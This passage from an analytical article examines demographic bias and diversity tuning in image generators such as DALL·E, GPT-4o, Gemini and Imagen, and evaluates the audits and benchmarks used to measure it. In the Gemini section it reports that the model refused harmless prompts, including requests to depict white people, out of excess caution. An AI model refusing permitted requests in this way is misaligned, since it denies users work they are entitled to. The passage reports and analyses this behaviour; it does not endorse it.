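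For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for the worst material. According to the system card, this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against showing women.

### Why OpenAI made the changes

In July 2022 OpenAI credited its early users with flagging biased images during the DALL·E 2 preview. Those users had generated more than 3 million images by 18 May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). *No quick fix*, a news article on the website of America's Black Holocaust Museum, also says that users soon began to report signs of bias.

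The July change came four months before the audit by Bianchi and colleagues and eleven months before Bloomberg's analysis, so neither can have prompted it. But early users and the red team, who came from outside the company, did have a part in the decision.

The cause of the 2023 tuning is harder to judge because the tuning followed the best-known audits. OpenAI attributed it to the trial of the early version. As general evidence that image models are biased, the system card cites academic work, including *DALL-Eval*, a benchmark that tests image models for social bias, and a 2021 paper by Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan. It does not cite Bloomberg, Bianchi and colleagues or Luccioni and colleagues. Staff could have read those audits without citing them, and a company has some reason to present a correction as the result of its own testing. Still, the trial found that the images showed mostly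 young white women, whereas the audits had mainly reported too many men. If the audits had driven the change, OpenAI would probably have described the problem as they did.

### System cards from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains much more data on demographic defaults. GPT-4o generates images itself, whereas DALL·E 3 was a separate program that ChatGPT called. OpenAI gave both systems underspecified prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and sampled each prompt 20 times.

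| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

The last row is the most revealing. For 54% of prompts, GPT-4o produced the same gender all 20 times. OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the figures divide among groups. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p it is

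H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 for an even split. A set of figures that is 79% male has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported only 0.27. The reported value is therefore probably an average over single prompts, most of which lean heavily one way. Much of the 21% share of women would then come from a few prompts that nearly always produce women, and not from a mix of women and men for each job. Prompts for groups of people did better, with 44% women and an entropy of 0.95.

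The DALL·E 3 results seem inconsistent with the 2023 card, in which OpenAI said the model depicted women by default. Different prompts could explain this, since trial users asked for whatever they liked and the 2025 test used short descriptions such as job titles. The new figure is close to the 87% that Leppälampi and colleagues got through ChatGPT. It is more surprising that 90% of the people depicted were white and none were Black, because OpenAI also ran this test through ChatGPT, where the rewriting was supposed to add variety. Either the tuning had never worked well for images of one person or OpenAI had since weakened it. The disappearance of the equal-probability rule suggests that OpenAI weakened it.

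GPT-4o's images did not come closer to the makeup of the world's population in every respect. East Asian and Indian people each made up 2% of the figures shown, although China and India together have over a third of the world's people. OpenAI no longer claimed to aim for a match with the world's population. It wrote that there was no single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted defaults to suit each user's location. It planned to do this by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change the model and not just the prompt.

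The 2025 card also reports a test for the opposite error, adding variety when the subject's demographics are already known, as with "the founding fathers". The people shown matched OpenAI's expectations in 97% of GPT-4o's images and 92% of DALL·E 3's. OpenAI did not publish the list of prompts. A year earlier, Google had paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people over this kind of error.

OpenAI's next cards, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), have no section on bias and give no figures for the gender or race of the people the model shows by default. They report how often the systems block sexual, violent or hateful images, and they cover deepfakes and biological risks. OpenAI may still measure bias privately. Balestri's test of GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 found over 96% white figures, compared with 67% in OpenAI's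 own test of GPT-4o. The two tests used different prompts, so without new figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether the default has shifted back.

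## How diversity tuning can falsify historical images

### One rule, two prompts

Diversity tuning needs a rule for when to vary the people shown. OpenAI's 2022 technique, for example, applied to any prompt that described a person without stating race or gender. Given "a firefighter", a system with this rule adds words for race or gender, perhaps "Black woman", and the model then draws a Black woman as a firefighter. Black women do work as firefighters, so the picture fits the prompt, and over many pictures the range of people widens as intended.

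Suppose the user types "the Founding Fathers signing the Constitution" instead. The system again finds a mention of people but no word for race. "Fathers" implies men, but a program that searches for words such as "man" or "male" could miss it. The system adds the same words, and the model draws a Black woman among the signers. The picture is false because the signers were particular people, all of them white men. The prompt doesn't state their race, so the system would need some knowledge of history to leave the prompt unchanged.

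Some diversity rules may have no exceptions. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) reprint an instruction, allegedly leaked from DALL·E, to diversify "ALL images with people". They had GPT-3.5 rewrite prompts under this instruction. In their informal comparison, the resulting historical images resembled the ones that embarrassed Google in February 2024.

Other diversity tuning methods can make the same error. *FairImagen* (2025) proposes a correction that doesn't require retraining the model. On prompts for historically male roles, the correction produced more women than was historically accurate, as did a rival method, FairPrompt. The paper concludes that such corrections must account for context.

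### The Gemini case

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were angry about its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about its apparent refusal to depict white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February and published an explanation the next day.

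Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company wanted to show a range of people because its users are all over the world. He said someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. His post cites no audit of image models and doesn't explain how the tuning worked, although press reports at the time described prompt rewriting.

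Critics saw a bias against white people. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming". Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described images that often downplayed or ignored white people. Raghavan replied that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

A diversity rule applied without exceptions would be enough to explain the soldiers and the Vikings. Adding other groups to scenes from European history is often inaccurate, so the errors would mostly replace white people whatever the developers intended. The rule doesn't explain why Gemini would refuse a request for white people. Google attributed the refusals to general caution but gave no refusal rates by race, which could have shown whether Gemini was equally cautious about every group. The users' examples are therefore good evidence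 that the effect was unequal, but weak evidence of the motive Musk alleged.

### Gemini's images of people since the pause

The pause lasted about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers and in English. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, but gave no details. Free users still could not generate people that October, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free users began to get the feature around February 2025.

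Imagen 3 was one of nine models tested by Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts. Twenty leave gender and race open ("farmer"), 20 fix the gender ("pope") and 20 fix the race ("samurai"). The researchers generated 100 images for each prompt and calculated two scores. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall is the share of the groups that belong there that the model shows. They combined the two as

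F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that draws only male chief executives has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½ for gender, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, which also gives 0.67. F1 therefore counts a female pope and a missing female executive as equally serious errors, which is a value judgement.

Imagen 3 had high precision and low recall, like most of the other models. Only Adobe's Firefly clearly added groups where they did not belong, but its recall was so high that it still had the best F1. The added groups are consistent with a September 2025 user complaint, cited by Popular AI, that Firefly had mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

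Imagen 3's high precision suggests that it did not repeat Gemini's error on a large scale. It does not prove that the model has learned historical facts, because a model that draws only men would get every pope's gender right and would lose no precision on chief executives either.

Later tests point to an almost uniformly white default. When Balestri generated 1,600 images of unspecified people with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in January 2026, a classifier labelled 96% of them white and none Black or Asian. Many had medium skin tones, so a human viewer might not see all of those 96% as white. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast vastly overrepresented white people relative to the US population. The model showed too few Black people even when prompted for "a person from Baltimore".

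These results may not apply to the Gemini app. Balestri used Google's API, and Raghavan had described the app's image feature as separate from the underlying models. Neither test included historical prompts. If the app does behave like the models, Google has gone from showing too wide a demographic range to showing almost none.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

The pause also kept Gemini out of the main controlled test of demographic factuality, meaning how closely the people shown match those who took part in an event. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called DoFaiR from 756 pairs, each consisting of a historical event and a group of participants, with 600 pairs for race and 156 for gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, a program searched Wikipedia for evidence, and GPT-4o then labelled which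 races or genders took part and which were in the majority. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to show the faces of representative participants. They then repeated each request with an added phrase, for example one asking for people from diverse racial groups. FairFace, the face classifier, labelled the results. For race, with its seven groups, the two most useful measures are

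accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

excess diversity = (groups shown − groups that took part) / 7

If only white people took part in an event and an image of it shows white, Black and East Asian faces, the image correctly includes or omits five of the seven groups, so accuracy is 71%. The two extra groups make excess diversity 29%. If the image showed only Black people, accuracy would still be 71%, but excess diversity would be zero. Excess diversity therefore misses cases in which one group replaces another.

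With the added phrase, DALL·E 3's accuracy for race fell from 64.90% to 56.63%. Its excess diversity rose from 18.98% to 28.44%, or from about 1.3 surplus groups per picture to 2.0. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.70% to 58.56%.

DALL·E 3's images were too diverse even when the prompt did not ask for diversity. Part of this excess may come from the FairFace classifier, since mislabelling one face in a crowd can add a whole demographic group to the results. Part may come from prompt rewriting by OpenAI's programming interface for DALL·E, which Shaw and colleagues avoided using for that reason. But Stable Diffusion 2 has no built-in rewriting and was about equally inaccurate, so rewriting is unlikely to be the main cause. Errors by the classifier or in the historical labels affect the results both with and without the added phrase, so they are less likely to explain the eight-point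 drop.

The paper's headline figure is much larger: a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. This is the average of four percentage increases in DALL·E 3's excess diversity, for two wordings of the added phrase and for race and gender separately:

(49.84 + 63.38 + 308.62 + 304.79) / 4 = 181.66

The two small increases are for race and the two large ones are for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because excess diversity for gender started at only 5.22%. It rose by 16 percentage points, compared with 9 to 12 for race. For one of the wordings, the published gender results for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion are also identical to two decimal places on all four of the paper's measures. This is almost certainly a copying error, and readers can't tell which model the results belong to. The race results are therefore better evidence, and they show a smaller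 increase.

DALL·E 3's images became more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. In the other cases where diversity increased, accuracy did not measurably fall, as one would expect for events in which several groups took part.

### Looking up who took part

Wan and colleagues also tested a fix they call fact-augmented intervention. Before DALL·E 3 generates an image, a language model identifies who took part in the event and adds those facts to the prompt. In one version, the language model uses only what it learned in training, and in the other it uses retrieved Wikipedia articles. For comparison, the researchers also tried telling a language model to think step by step. The table gives the race results for DALL·E 3 when prompts included a request for people from diverse groups.

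| Prompt | Accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| With request for diversity | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| Request plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 21.08% |
| Request plus facts from memory | 66.09% | 21.95% |
| Request plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 14.95% |

Looking up the facts more than offset the loss. With the other wording of the request, accuracy was slightly higher still, at 69.46%, compared with 60.89% when the facts came from memory.

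Wan and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as a failure. In one of their examples, the language model correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, but it gave the request for diversity priority over that fact and produced a plan to include women. For race, however, reasoning alone recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

The test favored the Wikipedia version because it searched with the same kinds of query that the researchers had used to determine the correct labels, so it probably often retrieved the same passages. A fairer test would compare its pictures with labels that historians drew up independently. Even with this repair, DALL·E 3 got about three in ten of the group labels wrong.

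### Is the trade-off necessary?

The phrase "factuality tax" suggests that increasing diversity always reduces accuracy to some degree. DoFaiR alone can't show whether this is true because all its prompts are historical. A fix that reduced demographic diversity for every prompt would score well on many of them, but it would also make models show chief executives only as men again.

DivBench is more informative because it includes both kinds of prompt. Friedrich and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about the face of, for example, a pope several times, then took a majority vote on which genders and races were suitable. Their system added only suitable attributes to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this raised both precision and recall above the unmodified model's. Adding attributes at random also widened the range, but lowered precision.

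This is good evidence that one system can vary the people it shows as chief executives and still show popes as men, although it comes from one image model and 60 prompts. It is hard to decide which prompts have a fixed answer, and the benchmark lists "olympic medal winner" among those that fix a person's race. OpenAI's own 2025 figures also suggest that a model can improve on both diversity and accuracy, since GPT-4o showed a wider range of people than DALL·E 3 for open prompts and was more accurate on prompts such as "the founding fathers".

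Models without diversity tuning can also misrepresent history. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 17th century". They compared the people shown with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity at the time. By that measure, White people were generally overrepresented. FLUX.1 showed too many men cooking, and too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education scenes. Hellmann (2025) makes a related criticism in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*.

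GPT-4o's estimates are a weak baseline. For three topics with historical statistics, they were off by an average of 4.64 percentage points, but those statistics begin in the 19th century and are broken down by continent rather than race, so the estimates for the 17th century are largely unchecked. Still, where a model shows too many white people for a period, depicting a wider range of races would make its pictures more accurate.

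Shaw and colleagues argue that diversity and factual accuracy need not conflict. One participant in their study was making a collage about the women's suffrage movement and hesitated to include women who were not white, because many American suffrage leaders had held racist views. The participant decided to include them after reading that Black women had led suffrage organisations of their own, and the collage became more historically complete as well as more diverse. Shaw and colleagues add that people do not always object to inaccurate casting, as the acclaim for the musical *Hamilton* shows. Gemini's case differs because its users had asked for a picture of the past and received an unexplained change, while the audience of *Hamilton* knows that the casting is deliberate.

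### Prompts with no historical answer

Research can't determine who should appear when the prompt is "a firefighter". Raghavan's point about worldwide users supports showing some range of people, but it doesn't establish how large each group's share should be.

In 2022, OpenAI announced the world's population as its target, which counts everyone equally. But this target gives users in Nairobi and Oslo the same mix of people, which matches neither city. Giving each racial group an equal share makes the result depend on how the groups are divided. With FairFace's seven groups, East and Southeast Asian figures would together make up 29% of the people shown, and Black figures 14%. Popular AI objects that equal probabilities are a policy choice and can't match every country, profession and historical setting at once.

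Matching images to the workforce gives a realistic picture of a job in a particular country, including its inequalities. In the 2026 proxy study, the models came fairly close to American workforce figures for software developers, partly because they showed few Black or Hispanic people. The same images would fail a standard of equal shares. More data would not settle which standard to use, because the choice depends on whether a default image should describe the world as it is or avoid repeating its inequalities.

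Letting users decide avoids some of this. Google and OpenAI both accept that a system should follow an explicit request, so the dispute is mainly about users who state no preference. Shaw and colleagues tested ways to involve such users in the choice. Their 29 participants, all students at one American university, each made a collage of ten images with a plain image generator and then tried to improve it with three other interfaces.

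One of these interfaces rewrote prompts for diversity without the user's approval. Participants replaced an average of 1.7 images with ones it produced, and felt less in control than with the plain generator. One participant complained that its images of China's Communist revolution seemed to show present-day people "slapped into the wrong time period". Another interface suggested more detailed versions of the prompt, and participants replaced an average of 2.9 images. A third offered competing interpretations drawn from contested Wikipedia articles, with a reason for each, and participants replaced an average of 3.1.

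Participants gave the two interfaces that offered a choice similar ratings for control and appropriateness, and rated both higher than the one that rewrote prompts automatically. Having a choice therefore seems to have mattered more than where the suggestions came from. But choosing takes time, and the Wikipedia interface made users wait three seconds before they could accept an interpretation. When a program illustrates thousands of web pages automatically, there is no user to make the choice, so the developer still has to pick a default.
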